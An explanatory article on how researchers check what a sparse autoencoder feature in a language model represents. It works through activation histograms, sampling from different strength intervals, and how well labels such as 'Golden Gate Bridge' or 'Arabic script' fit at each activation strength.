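# Activation distributions and nearest neighbours: how to find out what a feature in a language model represents

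## What a learned feature is, and why its label is not enough

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks. In this field, a feature is a recurring pattern in a language model's internal activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to detect. A single SAE can have anywhere from a few hundred features to tens of millions. Researchers label a feature with a few words, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script", usually after reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. The label is therefore a guess based on a small and unusual sample. Researchers can correct it using the feature's activation distribution, which is a histogram of how strongly it fires across a large body of text, and its nearest neighbours, which are the features most similar to it.

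### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers at every token. Each entry in the list is, roughly, a neuron. You can sometimes find out what a model represents by looking at what makes each neuron's value large, but this often fails because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so you learn very little about the text from knowing that this neuron is active.

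One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) observes that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

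"Almost" needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. In two dimensions, if *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3), the products sum to 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If *v* is (−4, 3) instead, the products sum to zero, so the vectors are perpendicular. Doubling *u* doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions.

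Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a regular pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles cause *interference*. Adjacent directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.31, so when one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along a neighbouring feature's direction gives 0.31 even if that feature is absent. Interference does little harm as long as features are rare and seldom occur together.

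It is still unclear how far this picture holds for real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough to make the neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give an example with only one neuron. Suppose that four kinds of input, A to D, are equally common, that each is followed by a different token, and that the neuron can only be on or off. If it fires for A alone, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though no superposition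 is involved. With or without superposition, neurons are poor units for reading a model's activity, and other directions may be better.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for such directions. It takes the vector *x* of a model's activity at one token and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For each feature *i* the encoder computes

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

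where the vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The feature fires when the result is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity:

$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it writes when it fires, and *c* is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these quantities to reduce a loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

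$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to each feature's activation and so drives most features to zero on any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it makes fewer features fire but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so researchers find out only afterwards, by looking, that some features track Arabic script or DNA sequences.

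The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096. Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so the features may not capture a sizeable part of it.

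The factor $\|d_i\|$ in the penalty looks like a technicality, but every histogram of activations depends on it. Only the product of $f_i$ and $d_i$ enters the reconstruction. If the penalty applied to $f_i$ alone, training could halve every $f_i$, double every decoder vector and arrive at an identical reconstruction for half the price. The raw $f_i$ would then be a poor guide to how much a feature contributes. Templeton and colleagues therefore penalise, and report, the product

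$$a_i(x)=f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

A feature's activation strength is the length of the vector it adds, which is $f_i$ times the length of its decoder vector. A feature with $f_i$ = 2 and a decoder vector of length 3 has strength 6, and so does one with $f_i$ = 6 and a decoder vector of length 1. Bricken and colleagues had earlier held every decoder vector at length 1, which makes $f_i$ equal to the activation strength.

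The L1 penalty causes a side effect called shrinkage. Because it penalises an activation's size as well as its presence, features activate more weakly than they should, even where the concept is clearly present. Newer designs avoid this by enforcing sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. Among the large public collections, Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1) uses TopK and Gemma Scope 2 (for Google's Gemma 3 models) uses JumpReLU.

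### How a feature gets its label

An SAE outputs a number for each feature but no description of what the feature represents. To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, sorts the texts by how strongly they activate the feature, and reads the top ones with the tokens that activate it highlighted. Templeton and colleagues draw the examples they print from the top 20 texts. For one feature in their largest dictionary, these are passages that name the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature is labelled after the bridge.

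Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do most of it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced a method for neurons that later work has followed. An "explainer" model receives stretches of text with the neuron's activation marked on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron activates on. A model then predicts activations on other text from the description alone, and the description is scored by how closely the predictions match the real activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the method.

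OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 in this way. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, which means only that, by GPT-4's estimate, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations against a stricter standard, under which a neuron should fire on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. SAE features are much easier to label than neurons, but automated pipelines still infer a feature's concept by pooling the inputs that activate it highly.

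### What the label leaves out

Twenty texts are a very small share of the evidence. Typical features in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire 10,000 times in a sample of 100 million tokens. The strongest activations in the top 20 texts, one per text, are 0.2% of that total, and all of them come from the high end of the range.

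Labelling a feature from its strongest activations can mislead, because its weaker activations often look different. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations are on text about nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to be on text about international conflict in general. Someone who read only the top examples would label it "nuclear weapons" and have no reason to doubt the label.

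Before SAEs came into wide use, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about top examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, Google's language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Across four collections of text, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

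In a control from the same study, two annotators looked for a common theme in sets of ten top sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme. This result covers only neurons and random directions in one model. SAE features may well do better, but the top examples alone cannot show that they do.

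Bills and colleagues had scored their explanations on a mixture of top examples and random text. For a unit that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether the description separates large activations from zero. The practice changed in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues objected that many polysemantic neurons look clean in their top examples but respond to a mixture of things at lower activations. They divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and had an annotator score each interval without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score out of 14 was 0 for neuron intervals and 12 for feature intervals. Bricken and colleagues also drew on the whole range for their automated labels. They gave the explainer model 49 examples for each feature: ten from the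 top interval, two from each of twelve other intervals, five random ones, and ten in which the top tokens appeared in different contexts.

A feature's activation distribution is the histogram of all its activation strengths over a body of text, usually with the zeros left out. The share of tokens on which the feature fires at all is its density. A researcher can read texts from any part of the histogram's range and find how weak the activations can get before the label stops fitting. This helps assess the label's specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. It does not measure sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives examples of features whose labels score above 0.9 but whose measured sensitivity is zero.

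Labels also describe each feature in isolation, a problem that reading more of the histogram doesn't solve. In one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, over a hundred features respond primarily to the token "the", in different contexts. The label "the word *the*" would fit all of them, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. The differences can affect the model's predictions. In the same study, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, while a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier". Someone who had seen only the second feature could easily have labelled it "the word *the* in technical writing", which would also fit the first.

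Nearest neighbours address this gap. A researcher computes the cosine similarity between one feature's decoder vector and every other feature's, then reads the closest features alongside the original. (The encoder vectors $w_i$ would give a somewhat different list.) The method relies on Bricken and colleagues' observation that features for similar contexts have small angles between their decoder vectors. They suggest this is because such features push the model towards similar predictions, and so have to write similar activity. However, Barez and colleagues treat high similarity between decoder vectors as a possible sign that an SAE has learned the same feature twice, in which case the neighbour adds nothing to the description.

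## Recording a feature's activations and drawing the distribution

To draw a feature's activation distribution, a researcher needs a record of every firing in a large sample of text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a body of text and cut it into *contexts*, the stretches that the model reads one at a time.
2. Run each context through the model, and run the SAE's encoder on the resulting activity at every token.
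3. Wherever the feature fires, store its activation strength, the token and the surrounding text. For all other tokens, keep only a count.
4. Set the start-of-sequence token aside.
5. Plot a histogram of the stored strengths, once with a linear scale for the counts and once with a logarithmic one.
6. Report the density and the maximum strength, together with the text, the number of tokens and the context length.

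Storing only the nonzero activations keeps the amount of data manageable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in which typically fewer than 60 features fire on a token. At that rate, a sample of 10 million tokens produces at most about 600 million nonzero values for the whole dictionary. Storing the zeros as well would take 1.3 trillion values for a dictionary of 131,000 features.

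### How much text to use

If a feature fires on a share *p* of tokens, a sample of *N* tokens contains about *pN* firings. A feature that fires once per million tokens yields about 10 examples in 10 million tokens and 100 in 100 million. Ten examples are too few for a histogram, and they may all come from one document. A feature for Arabic script, for example, will fire many times in the same passage. Bricken and colleagues sampled 100 million tokens but took only ten from each context, so their sample covered about 10 million contexts.

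Most studies leave out features that fire too rarely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, 3.2 million tokens in all, and skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 fragments. That excludes everything that fired less than once in 160,000 tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) required 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, or about one in 13,000. Bricken and colleagues used a much lower cut-off of one in a million. These studies' findings apply only to features above the cut-off, and the rarest features are often the most specific.

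A feature that never fires in the sample may still work. If firings were independent, a feature with a density of three in 10 million would not fire in about 5% of samples of 10 million tokens.

### Which text, and how much of it at a time

The choice of text can matter as much as the amount. Paulo and colleagues counted feature firings over 10 million tokens for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They first used 256-token contexts from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text. They then tried 1,024-token contexts, the length used to train the SAEs, and text from the Pile, a public collection closer to the SAEs' training data.

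| Features in dictionary | Text | Context length | Fired 200 times or fewer | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | the Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

The first three rows describe the same dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature "dead" if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. By that standard, 15%, 5% or 1% of this dictionary is dead, depending on what the model reads. The smaller dictionary has fewer features that rarely fire, and Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger one learned more features specific to its training data.

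Context length matters because the model reads each context separately, so a feature can respond only to text that comes earlier in the same context. A token has on average about 128 others before it in a context of 256 tokens, and about 512 in a context of 1,024. Some features need several tokens of relevant text before they activate. For example, the DNA feature of Bricken and colleagues may stay off for the first few tokens of a DNA sequence. Gao and colleagues listed their use of 64-token contexts as a limitation, since 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The safest choice is the context length used to train the SAE.

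Text similar to the SAE's training data gives the fairest picture of the feature as a whole. A researcher who wants to know what the feature does in one domain, such as medical notes or chat transcripts, needs text from that domain. The two kinds of text can give very different results, even for a feature that behaves identically in both. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of tokens in Arabic script and on 0.02% of all others. In the training data of Bricken and colleagues, where 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, the feature would have a density of about 0.1%, and about 80% of its firings would be on Arabic. In a sample that is half Arabic, its density would be 30% and almost every firing would be on Arabic. A researcher who saw only the second sample would think the feature far more common, and far more specific to Arabic, than it is in ordinary text. It is better to draw a separate histogram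 for each sample than to pool them.

The choice of text seems to matter less for labelling the features that do fire. Paulo and colleagues had a language model use each label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. The median accuracy was 74% on text from RedPajama-v2 and 76% on text from the Pile.

### The start-of-sequence token

Many models read a special token before the text begins. It is the same in every context, so it carries no information about the text, but the model's activity there is often much larger than anywhere else. With contexts of 256 tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens contains about 39,000 copies of this token. A feature that fires on all of them will have a density of at least 0.4%, and its strongest examples may all be this token. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on this token for the Gemma SAEs, having heard that the training data for those SAEs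 did not include it. Storing these activations separately is safer than deleting them, because a feature that fires mainly on the first token is worth knowing about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extreme activity can also distort evaluations of whole SAEs.

### One strength per token, or one per text

The procedure above records a strength for every token. The alternative, called max-pooling, is to keep only the maximum in each text. This suits questions about whole texts, such as whether a prompt mentions a weapon. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses it to classify texts, and Paulo and colleagues used it in one experiment to sort contexts from weakly to strongly activating.

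A histogram of maxima is a different object from a histogram of token strengths. It has fewer weak values, because a strong firing hides every weaker one in the same text. It also depends on the length of the texts. If a feature fires independently on a share *p* of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once in a text of *n* tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a feature fires independently on 0.1% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 23% of 256-token texts and 64% of 1,024-token texts. Real firings cluster, so the true figures are lower, but counting texts would still make the feature look more active in longer ones, which is why density counts tokens.

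### Drawing the histogram

An invented feature fires 10,000 times in 100 million tokens, with a maximum strength of 11. The number of firings roughly halves with each additional unit of strength. The table groups the firings by strength, and its last two columns are for a sample of 110 firings, using sampling methods described below.

| Strength | Firings | Share of firings | Share of total strength | Expected in a random sample of 110 | Number in an equal-interval sample of 110 |
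|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 5,000 | 50% | 17% | 55 | 10 |
| 1–2 | 2,500 | 25% | 25% | 27.5 | 10 |
| 2–3 | 1,250 | 12.5% | 21% | 13.8 | 10 |
| 3–6 | 1,093 | 10.9% | 30% | 12 | 30 |
| 6–11 | 157 | 1.6% | 8% | 1.7 | 50 |

If the histogram included the zeros, the bar at zero would stand for 99.99 million tokens and no other bar would be visible. Even without them, a linear scale hides the strongest firings. If there are 5,000 firings between 0 and 1 and ten between 10 and 11, the second bar is half a pixel high on a plot 250 pixels high. On a logarithmic scale that begins at one firing, it is about a quarter as tall as the highest bar. The logarithmic plot shows whether there is a separate group of strong activations, but it makes rare firings look common, so the linear plot is still needed to see the correct proportions.

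For a feature that fires on only a few different tokens, each bar can also show which ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' plot of one such feature, apostrophes make up most of the bars, especially at high activation strengths, and the weaker activations include other punctuation marks.

The maximum activation should be reported with the sample size, because the maximum tends to increase with the amount of text sampled. Any division of the activation range based on the maximum will also change.

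#### Weighting by strength

An ordinary histogram counts a firing of strength 0.1 as much as one of strength 10, although the second adds a vector 100 times longer to the reconstruction. An "expected value plot" corrects for this by adding up strengths instead of counting firings. For each interval *b* of the histogram, it shows the share

$$W_b=\frac{\sum_{t\in b}a_i(x_t)}{\sum_{t}a_i(x_t)}$$

where the upper sum runs over the tokens *t* whose strengths fall in the interval and the lower one over all tokens. In the table, half of the firings have a strength below 1, but they provide only 17% of the total. The firings above 3 are an eighth of the number and provide well over a third of the strength.

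Bricken and colleagues used this plot to judge how much a feature's weak, off-topic activations matter. For their Arabic-script feature, most of the total strength comes from text in Arabic script, so weak activations on other text contribute little. The plot measures only what the feature adds to the reconstruction, so it would not show whether a small addition changes the model's output.

### How the activation function shapes the low end

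The left edge of the histogram depends heavily on the type of SAE. A ReLU SAE lets through anything above zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of this with a simple model. Before the ReLU, the encoder's value is high when the concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Every small positive value counts as an activation, so the histogram has a tall peak of weak activations next to zero, many of them unrelated to the concept.

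Training can remove these false firings by lowering the encoder's constant $b_i$, but this also reduces the true activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains this geometrically: a ReLU's threshold is also the point from which it measures strength. If the threshold moves from 0 to 1, an activation of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and one of 5 becomes 4. The stronger activation goes from about three times the weaker one to eight times.

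A JumpReLU SAE separates the two functions, because its threshold θ only decides whether the feature fires:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & z>\theta\\ 0 & z\le\theta\end{cases}$$

The histogram therefore has a gap between zero and $\theta_i\|d_i\|$, the threshold times the length of the decoder vector. Each feature has its own threshold, so the width of the gap can vary between features. A strength of 2 could be among the weakest firings of one feature but fairly high for another.

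With a TopK SAE, the cut-off changes from token to token. If *k* = 3 and four features would have strengths 5, 4, 3 and 2, the SAE drops the feature with strength 2. On another token, where the other features have strengths of only 1 and 0.5, it keeps that feature at the same strength. Gao and colleagues note that TopK in effect sets small activations to zero. The histogram therefore has fewer weak values, but no sharp edge, because the cut-off varies. A missing weak activation may mean that the concept was absent, or only that other features were stronger.

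For this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts* replaces TopK after training with a single threshold for all features, set so that *k* features still fire on an average token. Each feature's strength no longer depends on how strongly other features fire. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructs as well as TopK when fewer than *k* features fire on average, but worse when more than *k* do. A histogram made this way describes a slightly different SAE from the trained one, so anyone reporting it should mention the change.

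### Drawing examples from the histogram

10,000 firings are too many to read, so a researcher has to choose a sample. A random sample, in which every firing has the same chance of being chosen, represents the feature's typical behaviour. But in the invented example, a random sample of 110 would include about 55 firings below strength 1 and only one or two above 6.

Equal-interval sampling divides the range from zero to the maximum into equally wide intervals and takes the same number of firings from each. Bricken and colleagues used 11 intervals. In the invented example, each would be one unit wide, and taking ten firings from each would give 50 above strength 6. This method is good for seeing how the feature changes as it gets stronger. Its weakness is that the maximum sets the width of the intervals. If a single outlier had a strength of 110, almost all of the other 9,999 firings would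 fall into the bottom two intervals.

Quantile sampling divides the firings into groups of equal size instead. With ten groups, called deciles, each would hold 1,000 firings. A single extreme value hardly affects the divisions, and on average the sample has the same make-up as a random one, with less left to chance. But the groups cover very unequal stretches of the range. The lowest five deciles would all lie below strength 1, while the top decile would stretch from about 3.4 to 11. (For labels, Paulo and colleagues got somewhat better scores from random or decile samples than from top examples alone.)

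A percentage from an equal-interval sample does not apply to the feature's firings as a whole. Suppose that in the invented example the label fits every firing above strength 1 and none below it. It would fit 100 of the 110 examples, or 91%, but only half of all firings. To correct for this, multiply the result for each interval by that interval's share of the firings:

$$\hat q=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N_f}\,q_b$$

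Here $q_b$ is the share of examples from interval *b* that fit, $n_b$ is the number of firings in that interval, and $N_f$ is the total number of firings. The result is the correct 50%. Bricken and colleagues applied a similar correction when scoring labels. They included an extra factor for the feature's density because their sample also contained random tokens.

### Can a few numbers replace the histogram?

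Very low or very high density is a rough sign that a feature will be hard to interpret, but between those extremes density is little help in judging how clear a feature is. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens, and 292 others fired less than once per million. Almost none of the features in this very rare group made sense to them, and they suspect that the group is a product of SAE training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features firing on more than 10% of tokens also tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80 features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that almost none of the high-frequency features in a model that predicts protein structures had a clear interpretation.

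Two other statistics describe the histogram's shape. For *N* strengths $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{a_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{a_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Skew is positive when the long tail is on the right, towards strong activations. Kurtosis is large when a few values lie very far from the mean. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3 (some software subtracts 3 and reports 0).

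Cunningham and colleagues had reason to expect skew and kurtosis to matter. Interference from many other features should add up to something close to a normal distribution, as sums of many small independent effects usually do, so a direction that represents a real concept should stand out by its heavy tail. They correlated both statistics with each feature's label score, computed by the method of Bills and colleagues on a mixture of top and random texts. The correlations were positive but weak. The paper's text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Squaring these figures shows that each statistic accounts for between 2% and 6% of the variation in scores. Even this may overstate how useful the statistics are, because a heavy tail widens the gap between top and random texts and so could make the activations easier to predict.

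A single token can also dominate both statistics. If 99 firings have strength 1 and one has strength 11, the skew is about 10 and the kurtosis about 98. Including the zeros can make the skew measure only how rare the feature is. For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, with a small density *p*, the skew is then about $1/\sqrt{p}$.

Lim and colleagues later tested whether similar statistics predict which features recur when an SAE is retrained from a different seed. They measured success by the chance that a statistic ranks a random recurring feature above a random non-recurring one, so guessing would score 0.5. For SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, density scored 0.610 and mean strength when firing scored 0.780. A combination of six statistics, some of them unrelated to the histogram, scored 0.869. Mean strength was less useful on GPT-2, where it scored 0.637.

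*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds a similar pattern. Features that fail to recur fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that recur, and more of the recurring features have a very high mean strength. The paper also measures token entropy, which is higher when a feature fires on more different tokens. Recurring and non-recurring features both include low-entropy and high-entropy groups. A low-entropy feature could represent a single word or a meaningless word fragment, and only reading the examples will show which.

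Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the effects of steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activity to change its output. The aim was to find features that have consistent effects and disturb few other features. Across 300 features in each of four models, a broad set of measurements, including the geometry of the decoder vectors and the features' co-activation, predicted these effects better than density alone or activation strength alone. The advantage was clear in three of the models and weak in Gemma 2 2B.

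## How well the label fits at each activation strength

A plain histogram shows how often a feature fires at each strength, but not what it fires on. To add this, the researcher can check each firing for the labelled concept and colour the on-topic and off-topic parts of each bar differently. The on-topic share of a bar is the label's specificity at that strength, written $q_b$ in the formula for correcting equal-interval samples. This share usually falls as activations get weaker, sometimes to almost zero.

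### Concepts that a program can recognise

Checking millions of firings by hand is impossible, so Bricken and colleagues began with features whose concepts a simple program can recognise. One of them fires on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. For a token or string *s*, the program estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The score is above zero if *s* is more common in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Colouring the feature's histogram by this score gives the following shares. The last column is each share divided by the share among all tokens.

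| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Compared with all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the training data | 0.13% | 1 |
| All firings of the feature | 81% | about 620 times |
| Weakest firings | 25% | about 190 times |
| Firings above strength 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

The label "Arabic script" is wrong for three-quarters of the feature's weakest firings. The remaining quarter is still far more than chance would produce, because only about one in 770 tokens in the training data is in Arabic script.

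Like density, these percentages depend on the sample. If half of the text were in Arabic script, and the feature responded to both kinds of text as before, about 99.6% of the weakest firings would be on topic. A coloured histogram therefore needs the concept's share of the whole sample printed next to it.

The colours cover only tokens on which the feature fires, so they do not show what it misses. The Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different Arabic-script feature fired. To account for misses too, Bricken and colleagues compared the feature's activation with the program's score over 40 million tokens and found a correlation of 0.74.

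The program can also be wrong. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, it looked for strings of the letters A, C, G and T that were at least two tokens long, because a single token such as "CAT" may be an ordinary word. All ten random examples above strength 6 were DNA. (With a sample of ten, this would still happen about 6% of the time if only three-quarters of such firings were on DNA.) At lower strengths the program marked many firings as off topic. But when Bricken and colleagues read a set of examples, they found that the feature had picked out DNA in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the program. For instance, the program had rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which is not DNA but is a sign that DNA comes next.

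A feature for Hebrew shows both kinds of error. Some of its strong firings count as off topic, mostly because they are on spaces and punctuation marks, which are outside the Hebrew Unicode block. Some of its weak firings are on other languages in non-Latin scripts, which the label doesn't fit. The two look the same on the histogram, so one has to read the off-topic firings before concluding that the label is wrong.

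### Concepts that need a judge

Few labels are this easy to check. For example, no short program can recognise text about fantasy games, so a person or a language model has to read the examples.

One of the authors did the blinded scoring of 412 activation intervals. He scored each interval on how confident he was in an explanation of the whole feature or neuron, how well the interval's examples agreed with that explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether the tokens that the unit makes more likely also fitted it. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8 out of 14, so the median of 12 for feature intervals is high. Within features, however, the stronger intervals matched the explanation better than the weaker ones, possibly because the SAE had learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. The median also counts every interval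 equally, regardless of how many of the feature's firings it contains.

Templeton and colleagues passed the judging to a language model, Claude 3 Opus, in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. It scored how well the label fitted each firing on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **3:** the label cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fires.
- **2:** the label is loosely related to that text, or related to the text next to it.
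- **1:** the label is only vaguely related to the context, or related to a more distant part of it.
- **0:** the label is irrelevant to the entire context.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" applied the scale to about 1,000 firings for each of four features, labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". Some of the scores were checked by hand. For all four features, the strongest firings fitted the label very well, and the fit got worse as strength fell. Almost all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest firings are references to the bridge. Its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions, especially in San Francisco. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but its weak firings include repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

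This did not worry Templeton and colleagues much, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and had found that setting them to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They chose these four features because their labels were straightforward, so a typical feature's label may well fit less closely.

### The median firing

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, however, concludes from the same chart that the label doesn't fit most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings. Most are weak, and the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge by the study's own scale. The label fits only at very high strengths, which the post estimates by eye to make up less than 10% of firings, so naming the feature after the bridge is misleading. The post adds that the study hides how rare strong firings are by showing examples from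 evenly spaced intervals of strength. It proposes printing each interval's share of all firings next to its examples.

Whether a poor fit at low activation strengths matters depends on how the feature is used. Someone who steers a model by fixing the feature far above its usual maximum can ignore it. But if someone wants to shut a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires, most of the alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

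A reply in the comments under the post agrees that features shouldn't be judged by their maximum, but argues that strength has to count. Removing weak activations does less damage to a model's predictions than removing strong ones, so a fairer measure is the on-topic share of the feature's total strength:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\ \text{on topic}}a_i(x_t)}{\sum_t a_i(x_t)}$$

The objection is partly right, according to the same reply, because other computations in the model may use the weak firings. Someone who understood only the strong firings would not understand those computations.

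Both sides can be right, as the table shows for an invented feature that fires 10,000 times. Within each bin, on-topic and off-topic firings are assumed to have the same mean strength.

| Strength | Firings | On topic | On-topic firings | Mean strength | Total strength | On-topic strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 0.8 | 5,600 | 280 |
| 2–4 | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 3 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
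| 4–6 | 800 | 80% | 640 | 5 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| 6–8 | 500 | 98% | 490 | 7 | 3,500 | 3,430 |
| 8–10 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 9 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,280 | | 19,400 | 10,510 |

The label's overall fit is a weighted average of the five bins' percentages, so it depends on the weights. Weighting each bin by its number of firings gives 23% (2,280 out of 10,000). Weighting by total activation strength gives 54% (10,510 out of 19,400), and weighting all bins equally gives 65%.

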